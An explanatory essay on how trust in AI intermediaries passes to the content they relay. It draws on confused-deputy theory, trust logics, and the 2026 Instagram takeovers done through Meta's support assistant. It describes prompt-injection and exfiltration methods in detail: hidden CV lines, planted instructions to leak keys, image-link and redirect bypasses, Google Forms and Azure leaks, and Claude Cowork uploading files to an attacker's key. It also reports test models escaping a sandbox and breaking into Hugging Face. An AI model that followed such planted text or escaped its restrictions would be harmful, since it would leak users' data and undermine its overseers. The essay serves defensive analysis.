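# Transitive trust in AI safeguards: when vouching for an intermediary vouches for what it relays

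## What an intermediary is and how it can misplace trust

An AI system usually relies on intermediaries for some of what it uses. An intermediary is anything that passes content, requests or verdicts from one party to another. It may be a website the operator has approved for reading, a tool that opens files, a model that does part of a job, or a model that checks the system's actions. The origin is the party that first produced what the intermediary passes on. To vouch for an intermediary is to mark it as trusted, so that later checks skip it or are less strict with it. Trust here refers only to which checks run, so one program can trust another.

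Transitive trust is trust that passes along a chain. If A trusts B and B trusts C, then A in effect trusts C. People often want this. An employer who accepts a degree certificate, for example, relies on examiners the employer has never met. It becomes a problem when A never agreed to rely on C and may not know that C is there, which is called unintended transitivity. Computer scientists have formal accounts of when trust passes along a chain, but the basic problem can be understood without them. A large case of unintended transitivity came to light in the spring of 2026.

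### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it was extending an AI support assistant that could reset passwords to all accounts, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. On the last weekend of May, pro-Iranian images appeared on two prominent Instagram accounts, one belonging to the Space Force's most senior enlisted member and the other to the White House under Barack Obama. The security journalist Krebs (2026) connected the defacements with instructions then circulating on Telegram. Attackers told the assistant to add their own email address to someone else's account, and the means of resetting the password then went to that address.

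The story of the takeovers broke in June, but Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dated the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. The filing put the number of people affected at 20,225. That figure may be closer to a maximum than a minimum, although Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, wrote "at least" before it. When Meta wrote to Nebraska's attorney general about the 37 users there, it called its count an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the accounts' real owners.

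The account system acted on what the assistant sent it, and the assistant acted for whoever had opened the chat, so the account system trusted every chat user.

Sources disagree about where the fault lay. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the Nebraska letter, maintained that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that because of a bug in separate code, the new email address was not checked against the one on file. In *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, the cryptographer Schneier (2026) was unimpressed by the news of a fix. He argued that there are many other ways to manipulate a chatbot, that nobody can block them as a class, and that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*, an essay for programmers, takes the opposite view, that a better model in the same position would have handed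 over the same accounts. On this view, the system lacked a check on who was asking. Human support workers had once supplied that check through their own good sense, so nobody had written it into software.

Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to the owner's phone, provides a near test of these views. Krebs reported the attackers as saying that their method failed on accounts with it switched on, and Meta likewise wrote in its letter that the intruders could log in only where it was off. The assistant was the same in both cases and just as easy to persuade. Schneier's verdict therefore holds when the chatbot's judgement is the only safeguard, but on protected accounts a second safeguard, which the conversation could not affect, kept the attackers out.

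The essay's argument has weak points too. Human staff are a poor benchmark because callers also trick them, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, pointed out to Krebs. The essay proposes tying each change to the authenticated session of the account's owner. This is sound in general but awkward here, because a person locked out of an account has no such session. Meta plans instead to compare the email address with the one on file before any reset begins. That would have stopped these attacks, but people who have also lost access to their old mailbox would need another way to recover their accounts.

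### Two compilers

Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there. That directory also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging notes to it. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the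 notes overwrote the billing records.

Hardy looked for the faulty line of code and could not find one. If the compiler refused every file outside the customer's directory, legitimate uses would break. If it refused only the billing file by name, every other sensitive file would stay exposed, and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging notes was correct when it was written and became wrong when the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. To notice this, they would have had to re-examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. They gave the permission for the statistics, but it also covered the customer's file names, because the compiler had authority from both the company and whoever ran it and could not show which it was using for a given write.

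Tymshare's first remedy was a command that let a program state whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no token for it. In the Instagram case, the email address served the same purpose as the file name. It specified where the assistant should send something, but was no evidence that the person supplying it had any right to have it sent there.

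*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a Turing Award lecture, gives an older warning about a compiler that, unlike Tymshare's, had been tampered with. Thompson described a modified Unix compiler that added a second password, known to him, whenever it compiled the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted this change, so he added another that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. From then on, the clean source still produced a tampered compiler, which in turn produced a tampered login program.

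A reviewer could have correctly approved that source code and still missed the problem, because the machine runs the compiler's output and the review did not cover the compiler. Reading the source more carefully would not have helped. Thompson concluded that you cannot trust code you did not totally create yourself, a standard no working programmer could meet. That may be too pessimistic, since a reader's note on an annotated copy of his lecture points to a countermeasure in a later doctoral dissertation. The fault at Tymshare was in the request that a sound program relayed, while in Thompson's example it was in the program that processed sound text, so an approval that checks only the program or only its input will miss faults in the other.

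### Why a language model is easy to confuse

A compiler at least receives its commands in a fixed format, while an AI agent receives them mixed with other text. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from its context, the text it has been given. An agent is an AI model that acts by repeatedly using tools and reading the results. The model writes a request, such as to open a web page or send a message. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Tools range from search functions to the packaged skills and connectors that vendors supply. After a few turns of this loop, the context contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, pieces of web pages and emails, and the model's own earlier reasoning, all in a single sequence.

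This makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, an AI system reads material containing text that it follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system because the recruiter's own software delivers the line to the model.

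By that definition, the Instagram attackers did not need prompt injection. They made their request openly, in the chat window Meta had provided for requests, rather than hiding it in a document. In *1st June 2026*, Willison (2026), a programmer who has written about prompt injection since the term appeared, thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection. Prompt injection is one way to confuse a deputy, but a deputy that never checks who is asking can go wrong without it.

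Engineers have dealt with systems that mix commands and data before, and have sometimes fixed them by separating the two. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could control the switch by whistling. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) recounts how a standard in the 1980s moved the control signals to a separate channel, after which whistling no longer worked. Databases had a similar weakness, known as SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can now send the command and the typed text separately, which prevents this.

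No such cure is available for current language models because, as David C explains, they don't distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token. He calls them "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

Developers label each stretch of text in the context as coming from the system's developer, the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train models to treat text labelled as tool output as information and never as orders. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how models represent these labels internally. They put identical passages of web text under different labels and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from a model's internal activity which label a passage had. Since only the label varied, the probes could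 learn to detect nothing else. The researchers then relabelled real users' messages as tool output. In the four models tested, the probes still gave a probability of 76 to 88% that the text came from a user, because how the text sounded had overridden the label.

In a further experiment, an agent summarised web pages, some of which contained planted text telling it to send a private file to an outside server. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when the probes rated the planted command least like a user's words, and 70% of the time when they rated it most like them. These rates are for models from 2025, and we can infer little from them about the models of late 2026. Even in 2025, plain planted commands mostly failed. In another test by Ye and colleagues, all but one of the models followed them at most 2% of the time. The researchers attribute this resistance to training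 on familiar attacks. If they are right, a low failure rate on known attacks is weak evidence of how models will respond to new ones.

David C may be too pessimistic, because the lack of separation comes from how people have built these models so far. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, built in some separation. A model represents each token as a vector *e*, which is a list of numbers. ASIDE passes *e* to the model unchanged when the token belongs to an instruction. When the token belongs to data, ASIDE passes *Re*, where *R* is a fixed rotation that turns each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees, so the same word enters the model in two distinguishable forms. The researchers placed stray instructions in either part of the input and scored models on whether they obeyed only those in the instruction part. Across six small models, ASIDE raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage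 points over ordinary training. The average success rate of injection attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

Those gains are real but well short of what the telephone engineers achieved. The method also requires someone to decide in advance which inputs are data. Zverev and colleagues have in mind an email program, which should always treat the contents of a message as data. But an agent's user may ask it to work through a checklist that a colleague emailed her. The model should then treat some of the data as instructions, depending on whose data it is.

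### Inward and outward failures

Misplaced trust in an intermediary can do harm in two directions. In an inward failure, untrusted content gains authority because it arrives through a trusted carrier, as the hidden line in the CV does. In an outward failure, private data leaves by an approved route. Moving private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration, and approved routes make it easier because they have the lightest checks.

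Tymshare's failure was only inward: its system applied the company's authority to a file name supplied by a customer, but no secret left the company. An outward failure can also happen without an attacker giving orders, as when an agent pastes a confidential figure into the search box of an approved website because the search works better that way. The Instagram case involved both. Meta's support system used its own authority to act on a stranger's request, then sent out a reset link that belonged to the account's owner through Meta's approved channel for such links. The two failures need separate defences, because a system can prevent one and still allow the other. Preventing inward failures requires checking where a request originated and what that party may ask for, while preventing outward failures requires checking what is leaving and who will receive it.

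### An office assistant

Suppose a firm gives its purchasing manager an AI assistant that reads her mail. The assistant can visit only the websites on an allowlist, which includes the firm's bank and a file-sharing service. It can use a file tool to open and save documents on the shared drive, and it can hand longer jobs to a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the work and reports back. A monitor model, which judges another model's inputs, actions or outputs, has to approve each action before it takes effect. The firm's IT department reviewed each of these arrangements and found it reasonable.

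Now a message arrives that claims to come from a supplier and gives new bank details. The assistant includes the details in a summary of the day's mail and saves it to the shared drive. At the end of the month, the sub-agent preparing the payments finds the details in the firm's own files, with nothing to show that they came from a stranger's email, and enters them on the bank's website. The payment request comes from an approved agent, is for an approved site and matches a document on the shared drive. The monitor model therefore lets it through, even though nobody at the firm decided that the sender of that message could redirect a payment.

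The same arrangements can also fail when the assistant sends data out. For example, an assistant asked to send a price list to a supplier might upload it to a competitor's folder on an approved file-sharing service. The allowlist would not prevent this, because it lists the service but not which account holders may receive files.

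## When trust in a carrier extends to what it carries

The firm in the last example trusted its assistant, the assistant took in a stranger's message, and the firm paid on the stranger's word. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, described the same pattern in computer networks. They pointed out that under some accounts of trust, B can add to A's trust assumptions without A's explicit consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. They called this "unintensional transitivity" and argued that nobody has to accept it. In their view, the usual proofs that trust must spread this way depend on unpalatable logical assumptions.

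Christianson's *Living in an Impossible World* (2013) later explained why involuntary transitivity does harm. People use trust online as a substitute for knowledge. If Alice could be certain what a distant machine was doing, she would not need to trust anyone about it. Trust therefore always exposes her to some risk, which she can accept as long as she chooses her risks. But if her trust automatically follows Bob's, and Bob decides to trust Rob, whom Alice believes to be an attacker, then Alice trusts Rob too. If Bob keeps his arrangements private, she may find out only after the damage is done.

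One of Christianson's examples is the distribution of public keys, the numbers people use to check each other's digital signatures. Suppose two local authorities, B and C, each hold the keys of their own clients, and a head office, A, stands above both. When a client of B wants the key of a client of C, B relies on A for it, and A relies on C. The client must therefore trust C, with whom she has never dealt. Since any client may one day want any other client's key, every client has to trust every authority in the tree, which makes the scheme hopelessly risky in his view. The scheme depends on transitive trust among strangers, whereas *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, a philosophical paper, treats such trust as part of an ideal that few human communities, mostly small ones, live up to.

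Other writers find it odd to deny that trust is transitive. *Misunderstanding Trust* (2012), a post on a software security blog, argues that the standard counterexamples switch from one task to another. Passengers may trust a pilot to fly, and the pilot may trust a friend to handle guns, but nothing follows about whether the passengers trust the friend. In its view, trust does pass on when the task stays the same. If the pilot trusts a chimpanzee to fly, hands over the controls and takes a nap, the passengers' lives depend on the chimpanzee, whether they know it or not.

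This is right about the danger, and Christianson would agree, although he calls it reliance. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol even if she has never heard of her. The blog's author also recommends "relies on" as the better phrase. The remaining dispute is over whether exposure to someone implies permission for them. The passengers depend on the chimpanzee, but an airline would be wrong to treat their tickets as consent to it. A designer can accept both points by assuming that exposure always passes down the chain and not letting permission pass by default. A reader of the post quoted similar advice from American government guidelines on cloud computing: because trust is "often not transitive", providers should disclose their subcontractors before the customer signs. The blog's author replied that the contracts and audits this would require rarely happen.

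### Doing a job and recommending someone for it

The same author concedes that trust comes in degrees. You may trust a surgeon who has done 300 operations, and she may trust a colleague who has done six, but you would still rather not have the colleague operate on you. *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang and Bhuiyan, 2008) offers a way to calculate with degrees of trust, and also distinguishes two kinds of trust. Suppose Alice needs a mechanic, and Bob recommends David. Bob has functional trust in David, because David will do the work. Alice has referral trust in Bob, because she needs only his advice to be good, and he can give good advice without being able to repair a car himself.

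A recommendation can mislead even when it is honest and based on justified trust. In Christianson's version of the garage story, Bob recommends Carol to Alice because Carol has always looked after his car very well. Carol did so because she would like to go out with him, and Alice gets worse service. Bob's trust in Carol is justified and he told Alice the truth, but his experience was not evidence of how Carol treats ordinary customers.

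When a firm approves a file-sharing service, it usually trusts the service to store files and return them intact, which is functional trust. The approval includes no referral trust, because the service does not recommend the people who upload the files. An agent that believes a document because it came from the approved service is mistaking reliable storage for a recommendation of the uploader.

Jøsang and Bhuiyan write an opinion as three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. They add a fourth, a default for when evidence is lacking, but it doesn't affect the steps below. The first three can come from experience. After *r* good and *s* bad outcomes, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2), so uncertainty shrinks as evidence builds up.

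Their discount rule gives A's opinion of C when A knows C only through B. If A's opinion of B is (*b*₁, *d*₁, *u*₁) and B's opinion of C is (*b*₂, *d*₂, *u*₂), then A's opinion of C is (*b*₁*b*₂, *b*₁*d*₂, *d*₁ + *u*₁ + *b*₁*u*₂). Suppose a firm's opinion of a carrier is (0.9, 0, 0.1), which corresponds to 18 good outcomes and no bad ones. The carrier's opinion of an origin is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), or five good outcomes and three bad. The firm's opinion of the origin should then be:

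- belief: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45
- disbelief: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27
- uncertainty: 0 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

A system that vouches silently skips this calculation. It gives the content the same (0.9, 0, 0.1) as the carrier, as though the carrier had written it. Belief in the content doubles from 0.45 to 0.9, and the result no longer accounts for the three bad outcomes.

Under the discount rule, a carrier can never make content more credible than the carrier finds it. Even a perfect carrier, at (1, 0, 0), would pass on the origin's 0.5 unchanged. Many carriers have no opinion of the origin, written (0, 0, 1), and the rule then gives the firm (0, 0, 1) too, however good the carrier is. Doubts about the carrier add uncertainty but never disbelief, which is sensible because an unreliable messenger gives no reason to think the message false. Belief also falls along long chains. In Jøsang and Bhuiyan's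 example of three links, each at (0.9, 0, 0.1), it falls to 0.729.

The 0.9 summarises how a carrier behaved in ordinary use, so it is a weak guide when an attacker chooses the occasion. A mailbox that has delivered 18 honest invoices gives little assurance about the nineteenth if a fraudster wrote it. The rule is therefore more useful for showing which way trust may move than for setting a threshold for paying invoices.

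### Saying and quoting

A payment system either pays an invoice or doesn't, so it has to decide whether a request counts as coming from someone entitled to make it. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) sets out a logic for such yes-or-no decisions. It calls anything that can make a statement a principal, which includes people, machines, programs, and channels such as a wire or an encrypted connection. In this logic, *A says s* means that we may proceed as though A had made the statement *s*. A *speaks for* B if, whenever A says something, we may conclude that B says it too. For example, a terminal speaks for the user who has logged in at it.

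"Speaks for" is transitive by design. If a key speaks for an employee, and the employee speaks for a group that may read a file, then a request signed with the key counts as the group's request. Without such chains, the program guarding the file could not act on a signature. But a principal has to create each link. Under Lampson and colleagues' handoff rule, B comes to speak for A when A, or someone who already speaks for A, says so. The link can also be limited, for example to read requests or to a single file.

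The logic treats quotation separately. *A | B says s* means that A says that B says *s*. B may never have said it, they add, because A "could be mistaken or lying". Suppose a tool fetches a web page that contains the statement *s*. The accurate record is

*the tool says that the page says s*

and the failure consists in reading this as

*the tool says s*.

Even if the page did contain *s*, this reading would be sound only if the page spoke for the tool, and nobody gave it that authority. Hardy's compiler example has the same flaw. The compiler passed on the customer's request to write to the billing file, and the operating system treated the request as the compiler's own. In the office example, the assistant left out the source when it saved its summary. The firm could safely have kept "An email says that the account number has changed" on file, because that was true. Instead, the assistant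 saved "The account number has changed", which put the fraudster's claim in the firm's records as fact.

Lampson and colleagues avoid the mistake by keeping both names on the request. A server that works on a user's behalf acts as *server for user*, a compound principal that exists only if the user has delegated to the server and the server has accepted. The program guarding a file receives both names and can refuse a request from the pair even if it would have granted the same request from the user alone. A language model provides no such guarantee, because it receives both names as text in the same sequence as the rest of its input. Even a perfect record of who said what would not show whether the statements were true.

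### Carrying and endorsing

An intermediary can deliver content without endorsing it. Endorsing content means deliberately raising the trust given to it after a stated check. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* with a $100 expense claim. One agent may pass along a signed approval without being entitled to sign it, and another may ask the payment tool to pay without being entitled to approve anything. They had the tool itself check signatures, for instance that two of three named parties had signed for this particular payment. When the signatures were invalid, two of the models still requested the protected action in 52% and 54% of trials, and the tool carried out none of those requests.

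The tool's design guaranteed that result, because the tool was ordinary software that rejected invalid signatures. The models could not have done the tool's job. But a false claim got through the tool when the attackers controlled enough signers.

In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that a step can raise a claim's standing only if it adds a new observation or applies a rule of inference that has been independently shown to be correct. Passing the claim through a tool is not enough. They sort tools into observers, such as sensors and database queries, computations, such as sorting, and generators, such as another language model. Common agent software records all their results as observations, so a model's guess that a task is risky gets the same standing as a thermometer reading. They call this effect semantic laundering.

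Their remedy is to label tools by class and never count a generator's output as an observation. This would help, but it trusts observers too much. The file tool in the office example is an observer in their sense, and it correctly reported that the shared drive contained certain bank details. But the firm needed to know whether the account belonged to the supplier, and the tool had observed nothing about that.

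A party can reasonably trust what an intermediary relays when the intermediary has checked the property that the party relies on. An employer can accept a degree certificate because the university examined the candidate in the subject. A virus scan of an emailed invoice checks the file for known malware, and a bank's website may confirm that an account number is well formed. Both checks are sound, but it would be a mistake to treat them as evidence that the invoice is genuine or that the account belongs to the right person.

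An endorsement can also lose its meaning when it reaches someone else, as Christianson shows with a story about a backup key. Carol keeps the key to Bob's data and is about to lose power while he is offline. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain number. Bob and Carol have agreed beforehand that this message means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice trusts Bob, and Bob trusts Carol, but the message is false if Alice takes it literally. Christianson concludes that Bob and Carol have deceived Alice, but that Bob has not betrayed her trust, because he hasn't said anything to anyone. A tick in an "approved" column can mislead in a similar way if the department that added it meant it to cover only office supplies.

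Some content requires no trust in its carrier. Lampson and colleagues note that a digitally signed message can come from an untrusted store without weakening confidence that the signer sent it. Christianson makes a similar point about certifying software. Alice may rely on tests that Carol ran for the certifier, but the tests are public, so Alice can repeat them rather than take Carol's word.

When content has neither a signature nor a repeatable test, a model may treat the absence of a warning as an endorsement. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested eleven models on 40 requests that would be acceptable only with proper authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. When the accompanying note said that an agent had asserted, without verification, that the action was authorised, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model approved 9% of the requests. When the note said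 only that the action was authorised, the model approved 98%, the same as when the note said "VERIFIED". Most of the models were small, and some approved nearly everything even with the warning, so the figures won't carry over to the best current systems.

### A working criterion

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, turn these distinctions into a test. They state it for skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, but it applies equally well to other intermediaries. Content may direct an action that uses the agent's authority only if at least one of these conditions holds:

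- someone validated the content for that action;
- the user consented to that kind of use;
- the content's provenance is still visible where the decision is made.

Wang and colleagues call a case that meets none of these conditions a trust failure, but they do not guarantee that a case meeting one of them is safe. Eight of the eleven agent frameworks in which they tested skills already have approval settings that encode the same boundary.

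The redirected payment fails on every count. Nobody validated the bank details for use in a payment. The purchasing manager had consented to an assistant that reads her mail and prepares payments, but not to letting a correspondent choose where the money goes. And the assistant lost the provenance of the bank details when it saved its summary without mentioning the email.

Suppose instead that the summary had read "new bank details, according to an email received today". The source would then be visible, and the payment would meet the criterion even if the monitor model ignored those words. The criterion is therefore too loose, because a visible source helps only if the decision depends on it. When Hu's note described the claim only as "requester-reported", the Qwen model still approved 87% of the requests, compared with 16% when the note called the claim unverified. Zhu and colleagues found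 that authenticated evidence of delegated authority made two models 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on a false claim, and that the increase for true claims was about the same. The models had no other evidence to tell true claims from false ones, so the evidence of authority affected only how readily they acted.

Provenance can even weaken a safeguard. Wang and colleagues report that the frameworks that check a skill's origin use it to grant permission, not to deny it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has a setting that lets programs bundled with an installed skill run without asking the user. The source is visible, but its only effect is to switch off a check. The provenance condition is therefore useful only if the component that decides on a request also has a rule for what each origin may ask for and refuses everything else.

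Validation and consent can be too loose as well. If a language model validates content by reading it, the content may manipulate the model. *Causality Laundering* (2026), a paper on agents that call tools, holds that whatever raises the trust in a value must sit outside the model and resist manipulation. It suggests binding each such increase to a specific value or transformation. At the firm, a clerk could phone the supplier on the number in the original contract. That would validate one account for one supplier, but it would not make the next email from the same address more trustworthy. Consent needs similar limits. If the manager had once clicked "always allow payments based on files in the shared drive", then under a lenient reading she would have consented to the fraud.

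In other cases the criterion is too strict. The shared drive probably also holds account numbers that a clerk typed in ten years ago, with no record of their source or who checked them. Unless the manager's consent covers them, payments to those accounts are trust failures too, though they may be the safest payments the firm makes. Suppliers complain when their money doesn't arrive, so ten years without complaints is good evidence that the numbers are right, even if nobody set this up as a check. The firm could accept that history as validation for payments to the same accounts and still require a phone call before changing one. The criterion can also be too strict for trivial actions. If an agent needs specific permission to follow a link to the second page of a price list, the manager will soon approve everything without looking, so it would be better to allow some low-risk actions in advance.

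The criterion also covers only inward failures, because it concerns the content that directs an action. The assistant can upload the price list to a competitor's folder without any stranger's text directing it, and the manager did ask for a price list to go out. To catch this, the firm has to apply the same test to the recipient. Approving a destination justifies sending data there only if the approval covered the party who will receive the data.

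## Approved web domains

Organisations usually approve a website by its host name, the part of a web address that identifies the site. In the address news.example/search?q=rates, the host name is news.example, "search" is the path to a page, and the text after the question mark is the query, which specifies what the visitor wants. A visitor's software sends the path and query to the site with each request, and sites commonly log both. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how this can leak data. An attacker plants text that persuades an agent to request an address on the attacker's site with a private detail, such as the user's email address, in the query, and then reads the detail in the site's log.

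An agent with permission only to read web pages can also send short messages to whoever runs them. If a chat window displays images, a model can leak data without opening a page by putting an image link in its answer, because the window loads the image automatically. PromptArmor, a security company, found the same risk in messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram, which fetch links to generate previews.

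Users seldom notice these requests. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) points out that people approve a tool such as web search as a whole, without seeing the addresses it will request, and that interfaces typically cut long addresses short, which hides the part containing the data. Automatic filters that look for encoded text in addresses raise many false alarms, because many legitimate sites put it there too.

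Developers therefore restrict where an agent can connect by running it in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the outside, and giving the sandbox an allowlist of domains. (A domain such as example.com may have many host names under it, such as news.example.com.) PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) calls this list the primary defence against exfiltration over the web, because a successful prompt injection will probably leak nothing if the agent can't reach the attacker's domain.

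### What an allowlist achieves

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an allowlist and other defences on an agent built around a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They put a secret key in the agent's context and asked it to summarise a web page containing a planted instruction to send the key to an outside server. They ran each setup 30 times. With no defence, the agent contacted the server in all 30 runs. A system prompt telling it never to follow instructions from web content reduced this to 20. Tags marking the page as untrusted made no difference on their own, and combining them with the prompt reduced the number to 17. With an allowlist of four domains, the agent tried to contact the server in every run but was blocked each time.

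That last result follows almost directly from the design, since the researchers chose an attacking domain well outside the list. It is still useful because it shows that the allowlist kept the data in even though the model was fooled every time. The other figures come from a small model with a minimal system prompt and the secret in plain view, so they are weak evidence about stronger agents. The allowlist result carries over better because it didn't depend on the model's judgement. In August 2026 Willison was still endorsing the advice to run unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access.

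Lan and colleagues also report that their "redirect detection" filter blocked every attempt. The filter refused raw numerical addresses, certain domain endings, and paths containing words such as "steal" or "collect", but it did not follow redirects. The sample attack in their paper uses an address containing "collect", which a real attacker could replace with another word. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers may also get around the allowlist by sending data through a legitimate site that they have compromised or that forwards visitors elsewhere.

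### An earlier experiment in browsers

Web developers had already tried approving hosts on a large scale, using Content Security Policy. A website sends the browser a list of hosts from which its pages may load scripts, images and other material, and the browser refuses the rest. The system is mainly meant to stop cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code to run inside someone else's page. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) collected 26,011 distinct policies from a Google index of about 106 billion addresses. They checked the policies automatically for known ways around them and found that 94.72% gave no protection against cross-site scripting.

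Allowlists were only partly to blame for this. Most of the policies also permitted scripts written directly into the page, which disables the protection regardless of which hosts are on the list. The 2,437 stricter policies that avoided this and other obvious mistakes are a fairer sample. The researchers could still bypass 51.05% of them, and 41.65% had an unsafe domain on the list.

Most of the unsafe domains were reputable. Of the 15 domains that websites most often approved for scripts, 14 hosted something an attacker could use. One common problem was a data service that begins its reply with a function name chosen by the caller. This doesn't harm the service, so its operator has no reason to change it. But an attacker can supply code in place of the name, and the browser will run the reply as a script from an approved host. The median list of approved domains had 12 entries, and the researchers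 could bypass 94.8% of policies with lists of that length. Fixing the ten domains that caused the most trouble would have helped little, because the other domains were enough to bypass 66% of all policies.

Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended replacing the lists of script hosts with tokens. The website attaches a fresh, unguessable token to each script its own developers put on the page, and the browser runs only scripts with the right token. The site thus vouches for individual scripts rather than everything on a host. The tokens work for scripts and style sheets but not for images, so makers of AI products who use the same browser policy to stop image links from leaking data still depend on lists of hosts.

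### Sites that pass requests on

A redirect is a reply that sends the visitor's software on to another address. If a safeguard checks only the first address, an attacker can use a redirect on an approved site to send visitors to an unapproved one. *HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, describes a case in ChatGPT. Before displaying a link, ChatGPT submitted it to a check called url_safe, which always accepted bing.com. But Bing's search results are links on bing.com that redirect to the listed sites, so every site in Bing's index had an address that would pass. Tenable got its own test pages indexed and used their Bing links to get past the check. The flaw was still open when Tenable published its advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025).

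Software can catch redirects by checking each address against the allowlist, as long as it makes every request itself. It can't check the second address when an approved service fetches it from the service's own servers, as in Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, an assistant that searches a company's mail and files. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's genuine site, and the search text in the link contained instructions for Copilot. Copilot looked up an email and put its title into the address of an image.

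The browser policy for that page blocked images from unknown hosts but allowed Bing, which has a feature that fetches a picture from a given address for analysis. The victim's browser contacted only Bing, whose servers then contacted the attacker's site with the email's title in the address. The browser's policy had no control over that second request. The attack also needed a timing flaw. Copilot made image links harmless only after finishing its answer, by which time the browser had already loaded the image. Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical and has fixed it.

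Varonis, a data security company, advises treating any approved domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible way out. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* describes an earlier example from 2025, EchoLeak, in which the approved service was the link preview in Microsoft Teams. Even an internal service can become a way out. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models under test were permitted network access only to a package mirror, an in-house store of public software. The models had reached the internet through it and then broken into the AI hosting company Hugging Face.

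### Sites with many account holders

An approved site may also store the data it receives and make it available to one of its users. Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, allowed images from docs.google.com. PromptArmor showed that this domain also serves Google Forms, which can record answers contained in a request's URL. A malicious email could therefore make the assistant send the contents of other emails to an attacker's form. Willison reported that dozens of sensitive emails could leak this way and traced the cause to the rule allowing docs.google.com. He credited Superhuman with treating the report as urgent and issuing a fix.

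Google stored the submitted data and showed it to the form's owner, as it does for any survey. PromptArmor's guide gives the same warning about GitHub and npm, which programmers' agents often need for downloading code. Anyone can open an account and publish on either site, so an agent that can upload to them can also publish its user's data where an attacker will find it.

Cloud providers rent out storage and computers to many customers under a shared domain, such as amazonaws.com. Developers often approve the whole domain with a wildcard, an entry that matches every name ending in that domain. They usually need only their own storage area, but the wildcard also covers every other customer's. *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how ChatGPT's link check accepted windows.net.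 Any customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud can open a storage account under that domain and read the log of requests to it. Zenity Labs also bypassed the check with images stored on Azure.

Listing the exact host name closes this gap for cloud storage, because each customer's storage account has its own. It doesn't help with Google Forms, where all forms share a host and differ only in path. Weichselbaum and colleagues found that browsers could not reliably enforce approvals limited to particular paths. For privacy reasons, browsers ignore the path in the policy after a redirect, so a redirect on any approved host can lead to any page on another approved host.

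Claude Cowork could leak files even when a request went to the right host and path. Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer, as a preview in January 2026. It ran its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, which could reach very few domains. One was Anthropic's API, which lets other programs use the company's models. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the release, showed that hidden text in a document could make the agent upload the user's files to this API with an attacker's access key. The API stores files in the key's account, so the attacker received them. The user never had to approve the upload.

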